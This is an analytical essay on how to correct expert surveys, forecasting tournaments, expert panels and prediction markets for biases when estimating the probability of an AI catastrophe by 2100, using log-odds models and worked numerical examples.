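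exp(−(x − m)²/2V) × exp(kx)

Completing the square turns this into another normal distribution, with the same variance V and a mean of m + kV. Selection therefore raises both the mean and the median of the respondents' log-odds by kV, and subtracting kV corrects for it.

With V = 2.25 and k = 0.2, the shift is 0.45, so a true median of 3% appears in the survey as 4.6%, and an observed median of 5% corrects to 3.2%. A k of 0.2 means that someone whose odds are ten times higher is 1.58 times as likely to answer, which is a modest difference.

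The spread of opinion, V, matters as much as k, because selection shifts the results more when people disagree more. The survey gives a rough idea of V. If log-odds are normal and the median is 5%, a mean of 16.2% requires a variance of about 5.8. But some of that variance is noise, such as careless guesses or misread questions, and noise that arises only after someone opens the survey can't have affected their decision to open it. Only the spread in people's settled views belongs in V. Setting V to 2.25 treats about 40% of the observed variance as settled opinion.

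| k | Willingness to answer at ten times the odds | Corrected median, V = 2.25 | Corrected median, V = 5.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 times | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.26 times | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 1.58 times | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.3 | 2.00 times | 2.6% | 0.9% |

By the same formula, with V = 5.8, a k of only 0.32 is enough to turn the typical AI researcher's 5% into the summit's 25%. Suppose worry alone determined how likely AI researchers were to become safety leaders, and a tenfold increase in the odds they gave to catastrophe merely doubled that chance. The median safety leader would then say 25% without knowing anything that other researchers don't. With V = 2.25, the chance would have to rise more than sixfold. Safety leaders may still be right, but the gap between the two groups is poor evidence that they know more.

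### Did worried researchers answer more often?

The model needs a value for k, which can't be estimated from the answers alone. The claim that k is well above zero appeared as soon as the results did. Commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), the forum user lilly argued that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about AI risk, may therefore not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* linked the preoccupation with extinction to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat on par with nuclear weapons. Such an association could affect who responds if recipients recognise the sender.

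Grace began her 2025 reply by noting that the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Most recipients could hardly have declined because of the risk questions. Some could have guessed from the organisers' names, so in 2022 Grace sent invitations under different affiliations, including Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. She saw no systematic effect on response rates, though she does not call it a careful experiment. The mix of respondents could also change while the response rate stays similar, if a well-known name attracts some people and puts off as many others.

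She accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and that some have written to check that their colleagues were invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the answer she would expect from that community. Even if every one of them gave an estimate of at least 5%, removing them all would leave 53% of the remaining respondents at or above 5%, so the median would not change.

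Her best evidence is that respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought (it had come up in conversation a few times at most) also had a median of 5%. Such people are unlikely to have spent fifteen minutes on a survey out of concern about extinction, so campaigners did not produce the 5% median.

This evidence does not exclude a milder kind of selection. A researcher who regards all talk about the future of AI as hype may delete an email about "the future of AI progress", and may also think extinction very unlikely. Someone who expects AI to change everything may open it out of curiosity, without having given disaster much thought. Neutral wording can't prevent this, because the invitation has to state a topic. One of Grace's findings fits the pattern. Women were about 66% as likely as the average recipient to take part, and those who took part expected less extreme outcomes,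 both good and bad.

Some people also refuse on principle. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link for explaining their decision. Of tens of thousands of people, twelve used it, and two of them objected to the effects they expected such research to have, such as drawing attention from present risks to long-term ones. Based on a tiny informal poll, Grace said that such objections might explain 10% of refusals, though she thought that unlikely. If that 10% all put the risk below 5% and everyone else resembled the respondents, 53% of the people contacted would still put it at 5% or more.

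### What the usual remedies can do

Payment attracts people who have no interest in the subject, so it should reduce k. Varying the amount can also help organisers measure k. Grace suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 and estimating the effect. Suppose that $50 brings in 15% of a list, of whom 58% give at least 5%, and that $500 brings in 40%, of whom 54% do. Then the share among people persuaded only by the larger sum is about 52%, and we would expect a still lower share among those who refused even $500. The 2023 pilot had paid and unpaid groups, so it allows a small version of this comparison, although at a 15% response rate each group would contain only about 150 people.

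Comparing early with late respondents takes less work. In 2022, the first emails got a response rate of 8–9% and repeated reminders raised it to about 17%, so roughly half of the respondents replied only after a reminder. If the late half gave lower estimates, the people who never replied would probably have given even lower ones. Agreement between the two halves would be only mildly reassuring, because the late respondents may just have been busy, and we can learn little from them about people who didn't reply because they find the subject silly.

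Following up with non-respondents would be the best remedy if they answered. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and got only a handful of answers when they tried again with people who had ignored the survey. A follow-up needs a small random sample of non-respondents and a lot of persistence or money. Researchers would learn more about selection from 50 answers out of 60 randomly chosen non-respondents than from another thousand volunteers.

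Weighting gives extra influence to respondents from groups that answered less often. AI Impacts looked up demographic details for many non-respondents, so its survey can be weighted this way, but the effects are small. Women make up about a tenth of the people invited but responded at 66% of the average rate, so they are about 6.6% of respondents. Even if the share of women putting the risk at 5% or more were 20 points lower than the share of men, weighting women back up to a tenth would lower the overall share by only 0.7 points.

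Weighting doesn't always move the estimate in the same direction. Authors with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to respond, but their answers were almost the same as everyone else's. People who had been undergraduates in Asia responded less often and gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so weighting for this would raise the result. Weighting is worth doing, but it corrects only for characteristics that somebody can look up, which excludes how worried people are about AI.

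### Answers of exactly 5%

People asked for a percentage tend to choose round numbers. In the question about extremely bad effects, 42.2% of respondents answered below 5%, yet the median was 5%, so at least 7.8% of respondents must have given exactly that answer. A median in the middle of such a cluster hardly moves when the sample changes, until the change is large enough to push it out of the cluster and it jumps to another value.

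Two similar questions in the 2022 survey had medians of 5% and 10%. *2022 AI expert survey results* suggests this may be only because different people answered them and the median was close to the divide between those two answers. The jump from 5% to 10% is 0.75 in log-odds, but a few respondents on either side could cause it. The same explanation may account for part of an oddity Dickens noticed in the 2023 results, where respondents rated disaster from losing control of AI as likelier than disaster from AI in general. It can't account for all of it, because the mean was higher too, and rounding affects means much less. Naming a specific way for things to go wrong probably made disaster easier to imagine.

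Rounding also weakens Grace's comparison between groups, because two groups can both have a median of 5% even when one is clearly more worried. If 57.8% of a group answers 5% or more, that share can fall by more than seven points before the median changes. In the normal model, such a fall corresponds to a shift of 0.3 to 0.5 in log-odds, about as large as the selection effect for k = 0.2 and V = 2.25. Grace's finding that people who had thought little about the subject gave the same median therefore rules out a large effect of interest in AI risk, but not one of this size.

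Comparing shares reveals differences that medians don't show. AI Impacts reports that seniority had little effect on opinions, and most of its measures support this. But the share giving at least 5% was 54.4% among people with five or more years in their current field, 51.4% among those with ten or more, and 48.0% among those with twenty or more, so the median for the last group must be below 5%.

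One way to account for rounding is to assume that a round answer stands for a range of beliefs. Suppose a fifth of respondents typed 5%, and their real estimates were spread evenly, in log-odds, between 3% and 7.5%. The median respondent is then 39% of the way up this group, at about 4.3%. This is only 0.16 lower in log-odds than 5%, but the smoothed median changes gradually as the sample changes, which makes it much better for comparing groups or survey rounds.

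A more serious worry is that people who say 5% mean something far smaller, as the experiment with "1-in-X" answers might suggest. Grace replies that someone who believes 0.0001% and feels they must enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. It would also be strange if everyone who typed 5% meant a tiny chance while those who typed 20% or 50% meant what they typed. She thinks many of the 0% and 1% answers stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but points out that this doesn't change the median. That is true as long as the median stays well above 1%. With the strongest selection in the table, the corrected median is 0.9%, which is in the range where the answers are least trustworthy and the correction has little meaning.

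For the 2023 survey, it is defensible to subtract between 0 and 0.5 from the log-odds of the 5% median, which gives an adjusted median between 3.1% and 5%. The vague invitation and the answers from people with little interest in the subject are evidence against a much larger correction, but they don't rule one out. A survey needs a larger correction and a wider range if its invitation mentions catastrophe or its recipients already know the organisers for their views on it.

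## Superforecaster tournaments and mixed expert panels

A tournament can require much more of people than a survey. From June to October 2022, 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast threats to humanity, wrote out their reasons and tried to change each other's minds. Their final median forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100 were 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts, a gap of 1.84 in log-odds. Both groups answered the same question in the same months with the same background reading, so neither the wording nor the date explains the gap. It must come from bias, real disagreement or both.

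### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament. In a post written with the institute, Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while a companion post by Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts came from several fields, and only 23 AI experts answered the main questions in a follow-up questionnaire. The AI experts' medians therefore probably come from a few dozen people.

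The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage they worked in mixed teams, and in the fourth each team could read another team's summary of its arguments. They could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the prize money went to people who persuaded other participants, correctly forecast smaller events such as a limited nuclear exchange, or correctly guessed what others would say. Nobody was paid for being right about extinction itself, so participants had less reason than usual to answer zero.

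Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, which would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The difference between their short-run and long-run forecasts also fits a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only later.

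The participants' own accounts suggest that the groups failed to converge because they didn't discuss much. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, one participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details of the question. Their team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and a single forecast about pandemics had taken them 90 minutes. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in the comments on Hadshar's post, thought that the persuasion stages achieved little after the first couple of weeks because they spread people's attention over 59 questions. Another participant believed that the organisers had wrongly counted him as a superforecaster. The failure to converge is therefore weak evidence that the disagreement would persist after a thorough discussion.

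### Reciprocal scoring

Tournaments normally reward accuracy, but organisers can't check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) therefore argues that they should also test how well forecasters predict one another's judgements. The main method is reciprocal scoring, described in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). Organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records, split them into two independent groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median. The prize shrinks with the squared distance between the prediction and that median. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully and answer honestly should do the same, because her best estimate of the truth is also her best guess at their median.

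If she expects something else of the other group, the method can fail. In the paper's example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if all three give the same number. Answering zero takes no effort, reaching 100 million takes a quick web search, and reaching 500 million takes serious modelling. Nobody gains by switching if all three answer 500 million, but the same is true if all three answer zero. The paper's remedy is to include at least one forecaster who everyone knows will do the work, so the others have to do it too if they want to match.

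That remedy addresses laziness but not a bias that forecasters expect each other to have. Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI catastrophe by 2100 has a 10% chance but expects the other group's median to be 2%. She maximises her prize by answering 2%. In the paper's model, people also care about the truth, so their best answer is a weighted average of their own estimate and the consensus they expect. If she weights the two equally, she answers 6%. If the prize matters three times as much to her as the truth, she answers 4%. If many forecasters do this, the group's median moves towards what its members think other people believe.

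Private knowledge causes a similar problem, because evidence that the other group lacks can't help anyone predict that group's median. The paper's solution is large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a document, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. Ten years' experience of training AI models is harder to share with a team than a document is.

A 2021 experiment tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online. They forecast ten quantities, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. People were randomly assigned to one of three groups. Those in the accuracy group could win $100 for accurate forecasts, those in the reciprocal group for coming close to the answers of a panel of superforecasters, and those in the lottery group regardless of their answers. On a standardised error score, where lower is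 better, the medians were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. When the score also covered the ranges people gave around their central forecasts, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61).

Paying people to match skilled forecasters worked almost as well as paying them for accuracy on questions where skilled forecasters are reliable. The experiment can't show that the method works for AI catastrophe, where skilled forecasters may share a bias.

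The 2022 tournament avoided part of the problem by asking participants for their own forecasts and, separately, for predictions of what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The 2.13% and the 12% are medians of the participants' own forecasts. Reciprocal scores, which measure the accuracy of the separate predictions, matter only if someone uses them to decide whose forecasts to trust, but selecting forecasters this way changes the estimate a lot. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of AI experts by reciprocal score had a median of 3% for AI catastrophe by 2100, which is 1.5 lower in log-odds than the median for all AI experts.

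There are two reasons not to make that adjustment. First, superforecasters got higher reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Second, Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

The other reason is that if the penalty is the squared distance in percentage points, as in the 2021 paper, high guesses can lose far more than low ones. When the median is 2%, someone who guesses 0.1% loses 0.00036 and someone who guesses 20% loses 0.032, or 90 times as much, even though the low guess is further from the median in log-odds. People often assume that others think as they do, so under such a rule very worried participants would score badly and very unworried ones would score well, regardless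 of which group understood AI better.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now questions both groups through LEAP, which its *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey. LEAP has no prizes for persuasion and no mixed teams. It surveys 339 experts about once a month, along with some 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about a catastrophe of the same scale as the one asked about in 2022.

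| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it at least matches the best humans. For 2100, switching scenarios shifts the median expert's estimate by 1.7 in log-odds, nearly the whole gap between the two groups in 2022. Two people who agree about how dangerous any given AI system would be can therefore differ by almost that much only because they expect AI to progress at different speeds.

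For both 2050 and 2100, the LEAP experts' medians are almost exactly halfway, in log-odds, between those of the 2022 superforecasters and the 2022 experts. The LEAP experts are different people from the 2022 experts, so their lower medians don't mean that experts have become less worried. The LEAP experts also gave a lower chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, at 10% according to the Forecasting Research Institute, whereas the median expert in 2022 said 20%.

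The LEAP experts' near-term forecast was higher per year than the 2022 experts'. The LEAP experts gave 0.3% for about four and a half years, or 0.07% a year, while the 2022 experts gave 0.35% for about eight years, or 0.04% a year.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of Wave 9 doesn't show whether the gap between experts and superforecasters has narrowed, because it gives only the experts' medians for AI catastrophe. If superforecasters still estimate 2.13% for 2100, the gap is now 0.88, less than half what it was, solely because the experts' median changed. Anyone presenting 2.13% as superforecasters' current view should first check it against the full Wave 9 results.

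Superforecasters have raised their estimates of how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that their most common answer was "technology of the decade" in the first wave, in 2025, and "technology of the century" by Wave 8, when 43% chose it. The share of experts choosing "technology of the century" also rose, from 38% to 53%. This is only weak evidence about catastrophe risk, because a forecaster can expect AI to matter more without expecting it to kill more people.

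In Wave 9, superforecasters were more worried than experts about smaller disasters. Their median probability that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. The same correction therefore can't be applied to every AI risk. Raising the superforecasters' 70% by the 1.84 log-odds that separated the groups in 2022 would give 94%, far above the experts' figure. Whatever makes superforecasters' catastrophe forecasts low seems to affect only very large events.

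### Why superforecasters might be too low

Superforecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. This works well for elections and border disputes, but AI has never caused a catastrophe, so forecasters have to choose other past events to count. McCluskey recalled that many superforecasters looked at 75 years in which people kept promising powerful AI and failing to deliver, and suspected that the progress of 2022 was more hype.

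Superforecasters' training on short-run questions may shift their estimates in the same direction, because the world usually changes little over two years. Forecasters who have learned to predict against dramatic change will be right on most short-run questions, but the habit is riskier over the 78 years that the tournament's longest questions covered.

Outcomes since 2022 provide some evidence about these suspicions. Todd (2026) finds in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters underestimated progress over the previous 18 months by more than AI experts did. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and their beliefs about existential risk. Forecasters with good records don't always give low estimates,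 either. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, put the chance of misaligned AI taking over by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. A commenter who raised this kind of example admitted that community ties may explain the high estimate.

The follow-up questionnaire tested more directly how much expectations of slow progress matter, by asking participants to assume that powerful AI arrives by 2070.

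| Median probability of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 2.2 |
| If AI can cheaply replace all human labour by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 1.8 |
| If world output in some year by 2070 is over 15% above its previous peak | 1% | 3% | 1.1 |

Agreeing on AI progress closed between a sixth and a half of the gap. The range is wide because there were few experts and most people gave round numbers. The conditional questions also did not specify that AI had to cause the extinction, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. Still, a large part of the disagreement is evidently about what would happen after powerful AI arrived.

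### Why the experts might be too high

The organisers advertised for participants on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* directed applicants to a form that began with questions about their views on existential risk. Of those who took part, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup.

The worst-case reasoning used for surveys gives a limit here too. If the 42% of experts who had been to a meetup all answered above the expert median, the median of the remaining 58% would be at the 29th percentile of all experts. The same calculation for the superforecasters gives the 45th percentile, so recruitment could have distorted the experts' median much more than the superforecasters'. The 42% covers experts in all fields, and the share among AI experts may have been different.

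Dropout was just as uneven, at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. If the published medians reflected only the people who stayed, anywhere from 25% to 76% of the experts who started could have answered above the published expert median, depending on how the dropouts would have answered. For superforecasters the range would be 40% to 60%. One commenter suggested that the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas, because spending months debating the end of the world with people they don't know is an odder choice for a working scientist than for a hobby forecaster. He proposed giving participants a personality test and recruiting academics from unrelated fields as a comparison group.

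The meetup and dropout figures show that the two groups differed in who took part, but not how much those differences changed the medians.

### Anchoring by the briefing papers

Participants received background papers that listed earlier estimates of AI risk. A commenter on Hadshar's post went through the list and found 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. He suspected that experts were afraid to stray far from 5%, and that superforecasters were better at resisting the pull. (This is anchoring in the psychologist's sense, in which a number that people have just seen draws their answers towards it.)

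A simple model shows how strong the pull would have to be. Let w be the fraction of the distance, in log-odds, that the list moved someone towards 5%:

stated log-odds = (1 − w) × own log-odds + w × log-odds of 5%

Suppose the superforecasters ignored the list and believed exactly the 0.38% they gave for extinction by 2100. If the experts believed the same but said 3%, the list must have moved them 80% of the way to 5% on a log scale (w = 0.8). Even if it moved them halfway, their own belief was 1.8%, nearly five times the superforecasters' figure. Anchoring among the experts alone therefore can't account for most of the gap.

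If the list affected both groups equally, the published gap between them was too small. If w was 0.25 for everyone, the superforecasters' own median was 0.16% and the experts' was 2.5%, so the real gap was a third larger than the published one.

The list may also have kept some forecasts low. One participant, who put AI extinction at 22%, thought that others had taken the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 10 as the "doomer" position and had not wanted to go above it. Another recalled that perhaps an eighth of his group had used Joe Carlsmith's method, which multiplies the probabilities of six steps leading to disaster, with their own numbers. This participant suspected that the method itself produces answers near 5%, because people who can't picture a step clearly give it a probability not far from 50%. Six steps at 60% each, for example, multiply to 4.7%.

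All the participants had access to the same papers, so the tournament could not test any of this. A future tournament could easily test it by giving the list to a randomly chosen half of the participants.

### The adversarial collaboration

In 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and one subject, giving 22 worried and sceptical forecasters eight weeks to work on their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris slightly different figures, but with either pair the gap is more than 5 in log-odds. This is far larger than the gap in the tournament because the organisers had chosen people who disagreed.

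The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. Suppose a sceptic whose estimate is 0.12% would raise it to 1% after some alarming result that she considers 5% likely. To be consistent, she must also lower it to 0.07% if the result doesn't happen, so that the probability-weighted average is still 0.12%. Even after the alarming result, she would be 19 percentage points below someone who stayed at 20%.

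Even one of the best questions they found would, on average, close only about one of the 20 percentage points between the groups. Eight weeks of discussion did not bring the groups much closer either. This is better evidence of a deep disagreement than the tournament participants' failure to converge, because everyone in the discussion was concentrating on AI.

It also fits the tournament's earlier finding that the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, but disagreed about extinction more than about anything else. If both sides expect much the same things by 2030, the next few years can provide little evidence about which side is right about 2100.

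### Bias or disagreement

Forecasts for other dangers give one way to separate a group's general pessimism from its views on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute observed that, in percentage points, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. In log-odds, however, the two gaps are nearly the same for extinction. The median forecast for extinction through nuclear war by 2100 was 0.55% among experts and 0.074% among superforecasters, a gap of 2.0. For AI the medians were 3% and 0.38%, a gap of 2.1. Beliefs about AI progress have little to do with nuclear risk, so although the specialists in the two fields were different people, the gap on AI extinction may largely reflect how experts and superforecasters handle extinction questions of any kind.

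The gap between experts and superforecasters on catastrophe seems to be about AI. Experts gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and superforecasters gave 9%. Subtracting their AI figures leaves about 8% and 7%. Medians can't strictly be subtracted this way, and the 20% comes from experts in every field, but the groups were evidently close on everything except AI. This is a further reason to pool forecasts of catastrophe instead of extinction.

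Careful people can disagree about some questions of AI risk. In the team discussions that Hadshar summarises, sceptics said that companies and governments would not let AI control critical systems, because everyone would see the risk. Others replied that they would, because handing control to AI would be so much more efficient. Sceptics also expected regulation to work, and doubted that AI could kill people on a catastrophic scale while armies were trying to stop it. Superforecasters may know more than AI researchers about how governments and armies behave in a crisis, but less about what AI systems will be able to do.

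But a bias can also be specific to AI. Effective altruism networks attract people who worry about AI in particular, and a superforecaster who remembers decades of AI hype may discount AI risk but not pandemic risk. The comparison with other dangers can't reveal either bias.

An increase of 0.3 to 0.9 in the superforecasters' log-odds of catastrophe by 2100 is defensible if resolved questions confirm that they expected too little progress. Expectations of slow progress might explain that much of the gap. The correction would raise their estimate from 2.13% to roughly 3% to 5%. For the 2022 experts, a downward correction of 0 to 0.95 in log-odds is reasonable, because a differently recruited panel came out 0.95 lower four years later. This would give 5% to 12%. The two ranges meet at about 5%, but this does not independently confirm that figure, because both corrections come from differences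 between groups of forecasters, and all the groups could be wrong in the same direction.

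## Prediction markets and forecasting platforms

The main argument for trusting prediction market prices is that the markets pay for correct forecasts, which tournament organisers could not do for questions about 2100. With AI catastrophe, though, the payment may come decades after the bet, when money has a different value, or it may never come.

### Reading a price as a probability

A prediction market sells "yes" shares, which pay $1 if an event happens, and "no" shares, which pay $1 if it doesn't, so the two prices add up to about $1. Suppose "yes" costs 30 cents. Someone who thinks the event has a 40% chance expects to make 10 cents per share, so she buys, which raises the price. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% buys "no", which lowers the price of "yes". Once nobody sees a bargain, the price is a kind of average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by how much each is willing to stake.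 The weights should also improve over time because, as a commenter on Astral Codex Ten observed, markets let people who are consistently correct gain influence.

Traders gain influence this way only if their bets pay out. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* points out that traders who overestimate an existential risk can expect to lose money gradually, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens. If a single contract runs to 2050, the overestimators also lose nothing before then, so for decades the market cannot distinguish the two groups.

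### What a payout is worth after a catastrophe

In a prediction market on human extinction, nobody would be alive to collect the payout on a winning "yes" share. Even a trader who is certain that humanity will die out therefore has no financial reason to buy one, unless she hopes to resell it at a higher price. Any price above zero comes from people who hope to resell, want to make a statement or are trading for fun.

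A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity leaves most traders alive, but it may change what their winnings are worth. Let v be the average value of a $1 payout after the catastrophe, compared with $1 in ordinary times. Cases where the exchange has collapsed or the trader has died count as zero. If we ignore waiting for the moment, someone who puts the probability at p sees no bargain on either side when

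odds implied by the price = v × p/(1 − p)

so the price differs from her belief by ln v in log-odds. If half of the payouts never arrive and the rest buy half as much, v is 0.25, and a belief of 5% turns into a price of 1.3 cents. But v can also be above one, because a survivor who has lost everything else may value a dollar more than before. At v = 3, the same belief gives a price of 13.6 cents. Traders will also disagree about v. Someone in a country that would probably escape the worst has more use for a payout than someone in a likely target. No single correction therefore fits everyone in the market.

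### The survival effect

Extinction also distorts the prices of contracts on other events. Imagine a market on whether a die will come up 4, 5 or 6, in a world where everyone dies if it comes up 1. Death works roughly like a refund, because the trader no longer has any use for the stake. At a price of p, a "yes" share returns $1 on three of the six rolls, p on one roll and nothing on the other two. The trader breaks even when

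p = 1/2 + p/6

which gives a price of 60 cents for an event with a probability of 50%. Three of the five rolls that leave anyone alive are winners, so 60% is the probability of winning given survival. Adding a separate 10% chance that everyone dies before the roll does not change the price, because it removes winning and losing rolls in the same proportion.

In general, if E is the event and X is human extinction before the market settles,

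price = P(E) × (1 − P(X if E)) / (1 − P(X))

Suppose a treaty to pause AI development has a 20% chance, and the risk of extinction before settlement is 10% overall but only 2% with the treaty. A "yes" share in the treaty should then cost 21.8 cents. This distortion is small given the size of the risk, and it would usually be negligible over a one-year contract.

For a contract on AI catastrophe itself, the survival effect has a simple form in log-odds. If a fraction f of AI catastrophes end in extinction before settlement, the price is too low by −ln(1 − f). The medians from the 2022 tournament put f at 0.18 for superforecasters and 0.25 for AI experts, so the shift is 0.2 to 0.3. (It is already part of v, so nobody should subtract it twice.)

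The effect depends on whether people die before they can spend their winnings. If a contract on whether a company builds some dangerous system in 2027 pays out in January 2028, and the system kills everyone in 2030, the winners have two years to spend their money, so the contract's price needs no correction for this effect.

### The cost of waiting

A trader who is certain that no catastrophe will happen still has to wait until the market resolves for a "no" share to pay her $1. At 4% interest, compounded continuously, $1 in 24 years is worth e^(−0.96), or 38 cents, today. She therefore won't pay more than 38 cents for the share, so the "yes" price can stay as high as 62 cents without giving anyone a reason to correct it. In a five-year market, the "yes" price can stay as high as 18 cents.

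An exchange can reduce this problem by paying interest on the money that traders have tied up. If they could earn r elsewhere and the exchange pays i, the highest "yes" price that can stand for an impossible event after T years is

1 − e^(−(r − i)T)

| Years until settlement | Highest "yes" price, no interest on deposits | Highest "yes" price, 3% interest on deposits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 cents | 1 cent |
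| 5 | 18 cents | 5 cents |
| 24 | 62 cents | 21 cents |
| 74 | 95 cents | 52 cents |

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in 2024, and Polymarket followed in 2025 for some long-dated contracts. Paying the full outside rate would remove the problem, but even a small shortfall can sustain a price that is too high. The formula for a constant hazard gives that price if the interest shortfall replaces the hazard. The expert panel's 2% by 2050 is a hazard of about 0.084% a year, so a shortfall of 0.084 percentage points would be enough to sustain a price of 2 cents even if the true risk were zero. Traders may also fear that the exchange will fail before 2050, and a 1% annual chance of losing their deposit discourages them about as much as a 1-point shortfall.

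Play-money markets also have this opportunity cost. Scrooge McDuck, a forum user who has created AI disaster markets on Manifold, notes that holders of "no" shares can get better annual returns elsewhere. If a skilled trader can grow her play money by 20% a year, a five-year market has as wide a gap as a 24-year market with returns of 4% a year.

Records of resolved markets fit the theory. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found that prices were fairly well calibrated close to settlement, but prices for distant events were biased towards 50%. Cheap contracts are also subject to what economists call longshot bias, where people pay too much for bets on unlikely events. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025) found that buyers of Kalshi contracts costing less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average.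 At that rate, an event priced at 5 cents happens about 2% of the time, a difference of 0.95 in log-odds. This is only a rough guide to the size of the bias, because some of the loss goes in fees and most of those contracts had nothing to do with disasters.

Longshot bias and the cost of tying up money until a market resolves can make "yes" prices too high, while the fact that a payout would be worthless after a catastrophe can make them too low. These errors may partly cancel, but nobody can tell from the price by how much.

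### What the platforms showed in 2025 and 2026

The big real-money exchanges offer little on AI catastrophe risk. Asterisk (2026) examined every market on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to early March 2026. About 90% of Kalshi's trading volume was sports betting, and over 80% of Polymarket's was on sports, cryptocurrency prices or elections. The author, who runs an AI forecasting company, judged 6,797 of the roughly 194,000 markets to be potentially useful. Only a few dozen tracked AI, and questions about which laboratory would have the top model on a given date accounted for $25 million in volume.

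Asterisk found that higher volume went with better forecasts in markets lasting at least 90 days, but found no significant relationship in shorter ones. Serious questions can fail to attract traders. Kalshi's weekly Covid markets in 2021 averaged only $8,000 each. One of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed a threshold. A week later, the Omicron variant arrived and cases exceeded it.

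Manifold lets users write questions and bet a play currency called mana, so it has many AI catastrophe markets. The tracking site Accrue lists the largest, on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100, in *Manifold Creator*. Accrue shows the market's volume as $4.2 million, but the unit is mana. Most of the others are tiny. *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?*, for example, had eight traders and 338 mana in bets.

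Metaculus awards points instead of money, so its users don't have money tied up in their forecasts. But they also get nothing for a correct forecast about 2100 until 2100.

| Question | Platform and date | Figure | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population falls by at least 10% within five years, by 2100, from any cause | Metaculus, October 2025 | 35% | 413 |
| A global catastrophe, if one happens, is due to AI | Metaculus, June 2026 | 25% | 468 |
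| An AI catastrophe, if one happens, reduces the population by at least 95% | Metaculus, June 2026 | 30% | 329 |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive before 2100 | Metaculus, October 2025 | 2% | 76 |
| Humans go extinct before 2100, from any cause | Metaculus, November 2025 | 1% | About 1,700 |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | Manifold, June 2026 | 14% | 814 |
| Rogue AI causes at least a million deaths by 2050 | Manifold, February 2026 | 36% | 8 |

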